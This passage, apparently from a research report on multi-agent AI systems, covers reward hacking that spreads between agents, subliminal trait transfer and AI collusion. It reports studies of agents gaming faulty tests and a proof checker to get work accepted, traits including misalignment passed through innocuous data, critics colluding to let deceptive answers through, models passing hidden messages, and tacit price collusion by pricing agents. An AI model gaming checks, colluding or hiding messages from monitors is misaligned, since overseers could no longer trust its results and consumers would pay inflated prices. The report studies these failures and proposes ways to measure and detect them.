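Part of this gain comes from managing memory. A single agent that cleared its accumulated history when it ran out of room scored 74.9 on BrowseComp, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The swarm was also three to four and a half times as fast on WideSearch. These figures show that dividing up the work can improve performance, but they compare a swarm with one agent. To measure how much performance is lost by freezing the sub-agents, researchers would have to compare them with sub-agents trained alongside the coordinator. MAPoRL's results suggest that freezing reduces performance, although they come from models discussing answers rather than a coordinator handing out work.

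Freezing the sub-agents helps with part-level checks, because a sub-agent that passed a check is still the same model after the coordinator has trained. But the coordinator can still adapt to the sub-agent's faults. In the driving example, if the estimator were frozen at 4 metres short, the correction would grow to +4 metres. If the developers later installed a perfect estimator, the system would be wrong by 4 metres, compared with 2 after joint training. Only the coordinator adapts, which makes the parts easier to analyse, but it can depend more strongly on the sub-agents than it would after joint training. The coordinator may also learn to send its sub-agents unusual requests that no tester tried. Moonshot first trains the coordinator with small sub-agents and then moves to larger ones, so it can't rely entirely on the quirks of one version.

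Other developers use the same arrangement. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes AgentFlow, which has a planner, a tool user, a verifier and a writer, most of them frozen copies of one small model. In another system, a planner learns to write search strategies for a frozen model, whose ratings of those strategies are part of the planner's reward. If the planner finds a kind of strategy that the frozen model overrates, the model can't adapt, so freezing can make a part easier to exploit.

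Moonshot froze its sub-agents to make training work, and the document gives no safety reason for doing so. The credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey address one of the two problems that led Moonshot to freeze them. If those methods succeed and joint training also becomes more stable, developers will have less reason to keep sub-agents frozen, unless someone requires it for safety.

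## Teams of AI agents: copied behaviour, hidden signals and collusion

Freezing a model's weights stops training from changing it, but its behaviour still depends on what it reads. Language-model agents in a team read each other's output, so a frozen model can pass a check when tested alone but fail the same check when tested in a team.

### A cheat in the shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for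 example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because of the faulty test, the check rejected correct programs and accepted cheats.

Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7 per cent of its agents cheated. In live teams of 4 and 16, 94 per cent of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and teams working on those problems would have more cheats in the record to begin with. In a cleaner experiment, Vaid planted records that differed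 only in how many accepted cheats they contained:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column is well above luna's 7 per cent partly because the team instructions included a sentence explaining that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests. Vaid gave this sentence to single agents with an empty record, and 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when he removed it from their instructions.

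The results don't show that stronger models copy more. The oldest model in the table, gpt-4.1, changed its behaviour the most when one cheat appeared. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain these results better than differences in ability, but the ranking of developers varies between studies. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

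### Why the permitted interface did not help

Simon's short-run independence failed in Vaid's teams because agents affected each other within a single round. They did so only through a listed channel, the record that the designers had created so that agents could read each other's code. The cheats were ordinary code in the expected format, so an engineer who audited the messages for interface violations would have found none.

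The interface restricted the form of what passed between agents, but the coupling came from how they responded to its content. Testing luna alone would have correctly shown that it cheats 7 per cent of the time, but that figure would have been almost useless for predicting what it does after reading one accepted cheat. In the terms of an assume–guarantee contract, luna's good behaviour depended on an unwritten assumption that the record would contain no accepted cheats. Each agent that copies a cheat adds another example for the next round, which could push the loop gain above one.

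### Catching the cheat

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of luna agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, a second luna agent reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the record still showed a working example of the cheat alongside the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated as well.

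Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may learn a working method from the record. Changing only the label had a large effect, which supports the permission explanation. But most agents also copied cheats that the automatic check had labelled as rejected, evidence that they learn the method too. If they do, developers should remove rejected work from the record altogether, though Vaid hasn't tested whether this stops cheats from spreading.

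Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent who saw the same warning after the check had accepted the cheat. Timing matters less if someone can reset the agents. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

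### Spread through a network

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. On the first of two problems, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

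Direct copying can't explain all of this, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours and about 21 agents per network cheated (11 per cent of 191). In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. This suggests that honest agents' failures can also lead others to cheat, which is still coupling because one agent's result changes what another does.

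On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems that agents couldn't solve honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show how strongly agents can affect each other in these conditions, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, nobody planted the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a flaw in the automatic proof checker, and the platform then added that agent's fake proofs to a library that the other agents searched for good techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately before this, and that the checker then accepted fake proofs for the remaining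 34 within 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents audited fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools for removing a false proof.

When an incident wasn't designed as an experiment, it is harder to tell whether agents were influenced by others or were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm in which agents picked up exploits from a message board, but cautions that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by planting the records and deciding which agents saw the cheat.

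### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In Vaid's teams, a person reading the record could at least have seen the cheat. In *subliminal learning*, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which has four steps:

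1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences.
3. A filter discards any answer that isn't just numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about owls.

The student then often names the teacher's animal as its favourite, and does so more than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. Cloud's group found the same effect when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a tendency towards misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

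A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's number habits depend on the sum of two weights, u + v, and its liking for owls depends on u alone. Both weights are 0 in the base model that the teacher and student share, and the teacher now has u = 1 and v = 0. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers raises u and v equally until each reaches 0.5. The student then has half of the teacher's liking for owls, although its training data never mentioned them. If the student came from a different base model, in which a separate weight controlled the liking for owls, the same training would leave that liking unchanged.

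This fits the original finding that the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave very similarly. Later work has found some transfer between different base models, though it is weaker. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may also pick up a related trait. A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss part of the effect.

### How robust subliminal learning is

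Replications confirm the effect, but it varies widely. In the strongest example from van der Weijden and colleagues, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 78 per cent of the time when its teacher favoured him, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. Some Qwen students, however, became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma model and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Size doesn't explain these differences, because all three models are small and Ministral is the largest.

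Inspecting the data is a poor defence. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers written by animal-loving teachers from the control numbers scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary text can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students were trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher with a favourite animal. The preference transferred strongly for two of the five animals, weakly for two and not significantly for one.

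Researchers disagreed this year about whether the effect is an artefact of one training method. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) trains a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's weights, and its *rank* limits how many independent changes the add-on can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect peaked at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained every weight. The effect also depended on context. They trained one student with a system prompt (standing instructions) saying it was ChatGPT. It mentioned its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9 per cent when the prompt said it was Qwen.

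Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison after choosing the best learning rate separately for each rank. The peak at middling ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as rank rose. A student trained on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats named the cat 87 per cent of the time with a rank-1 add-on, and 3 per cent of the time when all the weights could change. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting point also strengthened transfer, as did more distinct training examples. With enough distinct examples, even training all the weights passed on the trait.

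The toy model gives one possible reason. If the number habit depended on u and 99 other weights, training all 100 would raise each by only 0.01, and the student would acquire a hundredth of the liking for owls. If only u and v could change, it would acquire half. Here, gentle, restricted training let in more unwanted influence, though a developer might expect it to keep such influence out.

Traits can also survive repeated copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten student models. Each student started as a fresh copy of the same base model and learned from numbers generated by the model before it. The original teachers always mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. Students did so 55.6 per cent of the time after one step and 21.1 per cent after ten, while the untrained base model never did. These averages come from three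 chains, and the researchers chose two of the starting teachers because an unusually large share of their answers passed the filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so little of its output passed the filter, and the trait died out.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction. Adding that shift to the untrained model made it mention owls. Testing each part's behaviour under only one prompt could therefore miss the trait.

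Subliminal learning requires training, so it can't couple two frozen agents while they run. It can couple parts when developers train one on another's output, including old logs from a team, even if the parts are not trained jointly and have no contact once in use. Nobody has clearly established whether stronger models are more susceptible. Cloud's group found more consistent effects in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models than in small open ones, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the difference could come from the training method.

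### How errors grow in a team

Agents also pass on ordinary mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, team and task set, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Structure | How it works | Average success | Error growth in the work logs |
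|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and their answers are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate and reach a consensus | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns and checks work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often independent teams failed. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, they estimated that errors grew only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The average success rates in the table imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and close to 1 for the others. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error growth by itself had no significant effect on success.

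The ranking is still evidence against equating weak coupling with safety. The independent agents exchanged no messages, which made them the closest to Simon's ideal, but they did worst. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4 per cent fewer on financial analysis. A coordinator was especially good at keeping agents from overlooking facts established earlier. Links between parts can therefore carry corrections as well as errors. But adding more links didn't keep helping. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents made up 1.8 per cent of errors in the centralized teams and 12.4 per cent in the hybrid ones.

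The task also has to be divisible for a team to help. In financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, centralized teams scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

It is unclear whether stronger models spread errors more. Kim and colleagues used one error-growth figure for each team structure, regardless of the model, so their analysis can't show how error growth changes with capability. Teams gained less over a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, but this result concerns the benefit of teamwork, not coupling.

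### Failures of design and failures of interaction

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure by having experts read logs from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives a breakdown from an early version of that study. About 42 per cent of the failures came from poor specification, such as unclear roles, and about 37 per cent from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or lost information. The rest came from weak checking or from stopping at the wrong time.

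On these figures, the largest group of failures began with the people who divided up the work, much like the premature modularization that Colfer and Baldwin found in firms. This is fairly encouraging, because developers can rewrite a role description. Cemri and colleagues raised one framework's success rate by 9.4 per cent by changing its workflow without changing the model, but they concluded that simple changes to prompts and protocols wouldn't fix most failures.

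*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed discussions between agents on subjects including medicine, coding and finance. The main problem often arose after the agents had given their first answers and seen each other's, when the group settled on a view too early or dropped a correct minority answer. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion corrected a wrong answer. The findings do support testing agents when they can see their teammates' answers. Neither study compared weaker and stronger models in a way that would show whether strength increases coupling.

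### Drexler's conditions for collusion

So far, none of these agents has needed a shared plan. Safety designs that use AI systems to check each other also have to consider *collusion*, in which a system gives a deceptive answer and its critics let it pass. Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent this. He lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five opposite conditions that disrupt it. The last column compares them with the teams covered so far:

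| Feature | Makes collusion easier | Disrupts it | Recent agent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems | Many systems | From a handful to hundreds |
| Holdouts | Partial collusion is enough | One holdout can spoil it | Honest agents could often warn but not block |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Often copies of one model |
| Dealings | Repeated, with every action visible | Single decisions, mostly unseen | Several rounds, with shared records |
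| Common knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Much of it is unknown to them | Instructions often describe the team |

Drexler expected developers to choose the conditions that disrupt collusion anyway, because they are useful for other reasons. Several different systems produce better proposals, different critics find more faults, and a fixed system with no memory can treat each question as a single decision. Developers have followed his advice to use many agents, but have done much less to make the agents different or limit what they see of each other's work. Most of Vaid's agents were copies of luna, and Moonshot's coordinator hands work to copies of an earlier version of itself. Developers use copies because they are cheap and convenient, and shared records because they let agents build on each other's work.

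Similar critics catch fewer bad answers as a group than independent ones would, even if none of them colludes. Suppose three critics are copies of one model, and each misses 10 per cent of bad answers. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same bad answer 0.1 per cent of the time. If instead 5 per cent of bad answers fool every copy, and the remaining misses are independent, each critic can still miss 10 per cent, but about 5 per cent will get past all three. Adding a hundred more copies would barely change that.

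Using different models is not guaranteed to help. Kim and colleagues tested debating teams on a web research task. Teams that mixed strong and weak models from one company did as well as or better than all-strong teams for OpenAI and Anthropic, and about as well for Google. In another test of 13 mixtures, some of which combined models from several companies, mixed centralized teams scored 12.6 points lower than comparable teams of strong models. Mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger member. These tests measured how often the teams succeeded. They did not measure whether different models make different mistakes, which is what matters for Drexler's argument.

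Drexler says that any one of several critics could disrupt a deception, but that is true only if the critic can block the answer. The DeepMind agents that complained had no such power, and Vaid's reviewer could reject a cheat but not remove it from view. Researchers have also shown that language models can sometimes pass each other hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, so a developer can't conclude from harmless-looking messages that agents aren't coordinating.

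### Pricing without an agreement

Drexler's conditions about the number of participants and repeated dealings have close counterparts in the economics of *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose n sellers offer the same product, and a high price earns them 100 a week in total, shared equally. A seller who undercuts the others takes all 100 for one week, after which everyone sells at cost and earns nothing. If each seller values next week's money at δ times this week's, keeping the high price is worth (100/n)/(1 − δ) to each of them. This exceeds the 100 from undercutting when δ is greater than 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. If the sellers meet only once, undercutting always earns more.

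In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would discover this for themselves. They used Q-learning, the method that sometimes learned to cooperate in Krueger and colleagues' game. Each program saw the previous round's prices, set its own and tried to increase its own profit. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't exchange messages. With two sellers, they typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high level.

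In the main version of the experiment, the programs' share of the extra profit fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four, so adding sellers hindered collusion, as Drexler predicts in his list. The only link between the programs was a public price, which any market needs. Checking each program separately would have shown it raising its owner's profit, as specified. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude in a market that never changed, which made it doubtful that the same would happen among real sellers.

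Language models remove much of that delay. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran a similar market with pricing agents based on GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Within a few hundred rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. A small change to the prompt, pointing out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units, led them to charge less, though still above the competitive price. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid price wars.

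Stephanie Assad and colleagues also found some evidence in a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose by more than a quarter when both seemed to have adopted the software, but not when only one had. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how each station set its prices, and they couldn't see what the software was doing.

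Fish's group chose GPT-4 after seeing that weaker models often failed to find a profitable price even without a competitor. Tacit collusion therefore seems to take some skill, at least for language models, but the experiments don't show whether models much stronger than GPT-4 would collude more.

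## Measures of coupling that could give warning

In many of the failures described so far, every part passed its own check. Developers who rely on such checks need a measure of coupling that rises before the checks stop predicting how the whole system behaves, early enough to change the design. The measure must also respond to influence through unlisted channels. Propagation cost doesn't, because it counts only links in source code. Courtois's error analysis and the small-gain theorem limit how strong links can safely be, but developers must find and measure the links before they can apply either result.

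### An influence matrix for three parts

An *influence matrix* is a table whose entry in row i, column j is how far part i's behaviour shifts for each unit of shift in part j's. Suppose parts A, B and C have this matrix:

| | Per unit shift in A | Per unit shift in B | Per unit shift in C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Shift in B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shift in C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

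A row sum is how far a part shifts if all the others shift by 1 at once, so C is the most exposed.

Each response causes further responses. Shifts of 1 in A, 1.26 in B and 1.64 in C produce new shifts in the same proportions but 0.29 times the size, and each later round shrinks by the same factor. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the pattern of shifts is its dominant direction. For a system of two parts, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of the loop gain. The total effect of a lasting push in the dominant direction is 1 + 0.29 + 0.29² + … = 1/(1 − 0.29), or about 1.4 times the push itself.

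The next table shows what happens if every part responds more strongly to the others:

| Strength of response | Largest row sum | Largest eigenvalue | Lasting push multiplied by | Rounds for a brief disturbance to fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.58 | 2.4 | 9 |
| 2.5 times | 1.0 | 0.73 | 3.6 | 15 |
| 3 times | 1.2 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 34 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 1.16 | no limit | never |

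Testing the parts separately would not distinguish these rows, because a push on an isolated part has the same effect in all of them.

The last column suggests a warning sign that is easy to measure. Developers could disturb the whole system slightly and time its recovery, without knowing the matrix or the channels. Ecologists look for slowing recovery in lakes and fisheries that may be close to collapse. Slow recovery can also result from weak links, as it does between the rooms of Simon's building, so the warning sign is recovery that slows as the parts get stronger.

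### Row sums and Dobrushin's condition

A row-sum test raises an alarm when any row sum reaches 1. In the example, this happens at 2.5 times the original response, and the system becomes unstable at about 3.45 times. The alarm never comes after instability begins, because the largest eigenvalue never exceeds the largest row sum. Between 2.5 and 3.45 times, it is a false alarm for someone who only wants to prevent instability, but it is more useful to someone who relies on part-level checks, because the system already multiplies some disturbances by at least 3.6.

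Row sums and eigenvalues differ most when influence runs one way. If an executor follows a planner exactly but never influences it, the executor's row sum is 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 0. No disturbance can circulate and grow, but someone who checks only the executor still learns little about what it will do.

Row sums also depend on the units of measurement. If the unit of behaviour is 1 for A, 1.26 for B and 1.64 for C, every row sum in the original matrix becomes 0.29. The row-sum test would then raise no false alarms in this example, but finding the right units requires already knowing the matrix.

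The test comes from a 1970 result by Roland Dobrushin about models of physical systems such as magnets, in which each site has a random state that depends on its neighbours. The influence of site v on site u is the most that changing v alone can alter the probabilities of u's states, across all possible states of the other sites. *Dobrushin's condition* requires the influences on each site to add up to less than 1, and an infinitely large system that meets it has only one equilibrium. In *Matrix Norms and Rapid Mixing for Spin Systems*, Dyer, Goldberg and Jerrum (2009) showed that a finite system forgets its starting state quickly if at least one norm of its matrix of influences is below 1. Matrix norms are measures of a matrix's size, and the largest row sum is one of them.

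Dobrushin's worst-case definition covers parts with sharp thresholds, such as the purchasing program that switches its whole order to another supplier over a one-cent difference. A tester who nudges prices while the suppliers are ten cents apart would measure zero influence, but the worst case includes the point where the prices cross and the order switches. However, nobody can test every condition a language model might meet.

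Measures based on worst cases also give more false alarms, but mathematicians have found ways to reduce them. *Trickle-down Theorems via C-Lorentzian Polynomials II* (Leake and Oveis Gharan, 2025) defines a smaller measure of influence that still guarantees rapid settling, and applies it to a telecommunications model in which neighbouring sites share a limited capacity. With a capacity of 3 and a load setting of 0.1, the older test can approve networks with up to 9 neighbours per site, and the new test can approve up to 68.

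### Influence matrices for language models

Tests on language models are still small. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, measured a matrix of influence between three agents that all ran DeepSeek-chat. Each agent chose among five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step, and another agent judged pairs of its answers for 20 rounds. After each round, the winning strategy's weight rose by 8 per cent and the losing strategy's fell by 4 per cent. Liu measured the judge's influence as the distance the weights had moved, relative to where they started, and found values between 0.157 and 0.352.

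The largest eigenvalue was 1.30, which Liu classifies as a cascade. But Liu sets each agent's influence on itself to 1 and acknowledges that any influence between agents then pushes the eigenvalue above 1. Without the self-influences it is 0.30, close to the original value in the three-part example. The measurement also lacks a baseline. A judge that tossed a coin would still reward one strategy and penalize another in each round, which over 20 rounds would move the weights by roughly 0.15, about as much as the smallest influence Liu found.

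Another approach calculates eigenvalues from the connections between a team's agents before the team runs. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, arranged small Qwen models in a chain, in a star with a central judge, and in a mesh whose agents criticized each other's proposals. Their eigenvalue measure rated the chain most stable because it has no loops. But over 100 runs of a 12-step task, the chain's accumulated error averaged 2,094, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star. Agents in the chain passed on small mistakes, while the other arrangements combined several answers at each step. A different measure correctly ranked how sensitive the three teams were to a deliberate disturbance, but a random ranking of three teams would be right one time in six.

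*From Spark to Fire* (2026) and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also propose eigenvalue thresholds for the spread of errors through a team. The chain's results suggest that a team could stay below such a threshold and still accumulate serious errors.

### The relative gain array

Chemical engineers have a similar problem to developers of decomposed AI. A plant has many simple controllers, which engineers would like to adjust one at a time, but controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together. According to Grosdidier (1986), in *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*, an interaction measure is meant to show when stable parts guarantee a stable whole. The oldest such measure is the *relative gain array*, which Edgar Bristol published in 1966.

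The array compares an action's effect when the other parts do nothing with its effect when they all adjust until they are back on target. Suppose part A of an AI system decides how much review each answer gets and is responsible for accuracy. Part B chooses the size of the model and is responsible for keeping the cost at a set level:

| Action | Effect on accuracy | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
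| A adds one unit of review | +1 | +1 |
| B makes the model one step larger | +2 | +1 |

If B does nothing, an extra unit of review raises accuracy by 1. But if B shrinks the model by one step to bring the cost back down, that lowers accuracy by 2, for a net change of −1. The relative gain is 1 divided by −1, or −1. If A responds to the lower accuracy by adding more review, B shrinks the model again and accuracy falls further, even though each part would have passed a test that held the other fixed.

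For two parts, the formula is

relative gain = g₁₁g₂₂ / (g₁₁g₂₂ − g₁₂g₂₁)

where gᵢⱼ is the effect of part j's action on part i's target. For larger systems, engineers put the effects into a matrix and multiply each entry by the corresponding entry of the transpose of its inverse. The textbook chapter *Interaction* works through a pair of controllers with the same four effects. A value between 0 and 1 means that the other parts strengthen an action's effect, and a value above 1 means that they weaken it. If A and B exchanged responsibilities, the relative gain would be 2, so they would hamper each other without reversing each other's effects.

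Part-level checks can pass even when the complete system is unstable. Grosdidier proved this for a broad class of linear systems whose parts keep adjusting for as long as they are off target. If a part with a negative relative gain is stable alone, and the rest of the system is stable without it, the complete system must be unstable. Making the parts adjust more gently doesn't prevent this.

The calculation assumes that the other parts always return to their targets, which is a rough model of strong optimizers. A negative value can therefore give warning while the parts are still weak. But positive values don't guarantee stability in systems of three or more parts. The array also can't detect one-way influence, so Dai's planner and executor would score 1, the ideal value. Finally, many AI parts don't have a measurable target to hold at a set level.

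The relative gain array describes only where a system settles, so engineers consider timing separately. According to the textbook chapter *Control Structure Design*, a slow supervising layer and a fast working layer have little effect on each other's stability if their response times differ by a factor of about five or more. Developers could easily monitor the ratio of response times between an AI supervisor and its workers, which would shrink if they sped up only the supervisor.

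### Transfer entropy

Information measures use records of normal operation, so nobody has to disturb the system. *Transfer entropy* from part Y to part X is how much Y's past improves predictions of X's next action, beyond what X's own past reveals:

transfer entropy = H(next X, given past X) − H(next X, given past X and past Y)

Transfer entropy from Y to X measures, in bits, how much Y's past reduces the uncertainty about X's next action that remains once X's own past is known. If Y tosses a fair coin each round and X always copies the previous toss, the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If X copies it 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite, it is 0.53 bits. For text, *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) masks one speaker's earlier messages and measures how much this changes a language model's ability to predict the other speaker's next message.

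One part's past behaviour can help predict another's even when neither influences the other, because something else may affect both. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with pairs of learning agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. They compared each pair's transfer entropy with a baseline from shuffled records. This test should give false positives for about 5 per cent of such pairs, but it gave them for 100 per cent in one game and 99.95 per cent in another.

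The false positives arose because all the agents explored a lot early in training and less later on. One agent's actions therefore indicated how far training had progressed, which helped predict the other's actions. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time kept this trend in the baseline and reduced the false positives to 5.25 and 5.5 per cent, though the rate was still 9.8 per cent with four learners in the first game. A developer watching for coupling to rise as agents train would be measuring behaviour that changes over time in the same way.

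*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of transfer entropy to update an influence matrix after every turn of a language-model team. The matrix covers messages, shared memory, tools and execution. The system raises an alarm when influence grows and its pattern changes in ways typical of a spreading attack. Venkatesh and colleagues report that it detects attacks earlier and more accurately than content filters and AI judges, and adds less than 1 per cent to the running time.

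However, CASPIAN covers only the channels its designers have listed. It also scales each influence by the total influence of the sending and receiving agents, so it would barely register a threefold rise in every entry, as in the three-part example. It is designed to catch an attack that changes the pattern of influence, not to detect that all the parts have become more responsive.

### Synergy

Measuring parts in pairs can miss influence that several of them exert together. Suppose two parts each choose 0 or 1 at random, and a payment goes through exactly when their choices differ. Either choice alone gives no information about the payment, but together they determine it, so they carry 1 bit of *synergy*, meaning information available only from both together. If the parts always made the same choice and the payment depended on it, their information would be *redundant*, because either choice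 would reveal the outcome. Checking each part separately can detect this redundancy but not synergy.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if they find synergy. For two parts, the total information about an outcome divides as follows:

total = redundant + unique to part 1 + unique to part 2 + synergistic

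Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four quantities, so researchers must choose a definition for one of them. Some of the requirements behind the competing definitions conflict. A full breakdown is also intractable for six or more parts, so researchers measure pairs or triples, or calculate only the balance between synergy and redundancy.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. Agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three sets of instructions: the plain rules, the rules with a persona for each agent, and the rules with personas and advice to think about what the other agents might do.

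Riedl used three tests:

- *Emergence capacity* is the synergy in two agents' current guesses about their joint next guesses. Riedl took the median over all pairs.
- The *practical criterion* is I(V; next V) minus the sum of I(Xₖ; next V) over all the agents. V is the error in the group's total, Xₖ is agent k's guess, and I is the information one quantity gives about another. A positive result is evidence of synergy.
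- The *coalition test* compares how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error with how well the best pair among them does.

Riedl created baselines by shuffling the records to scramble either the agents' identities or the timing between them. Taken together, the groups scored above the baseline on emergence capacity and the practical criterion under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a result on the practical criterion that was significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than chance would normally produce. A measure that detects a tendency across hundreds of groups can therefore still be useless as an alarm for one system. The practical criterion also subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it, so redundancy among similar agents can hide their synergy.

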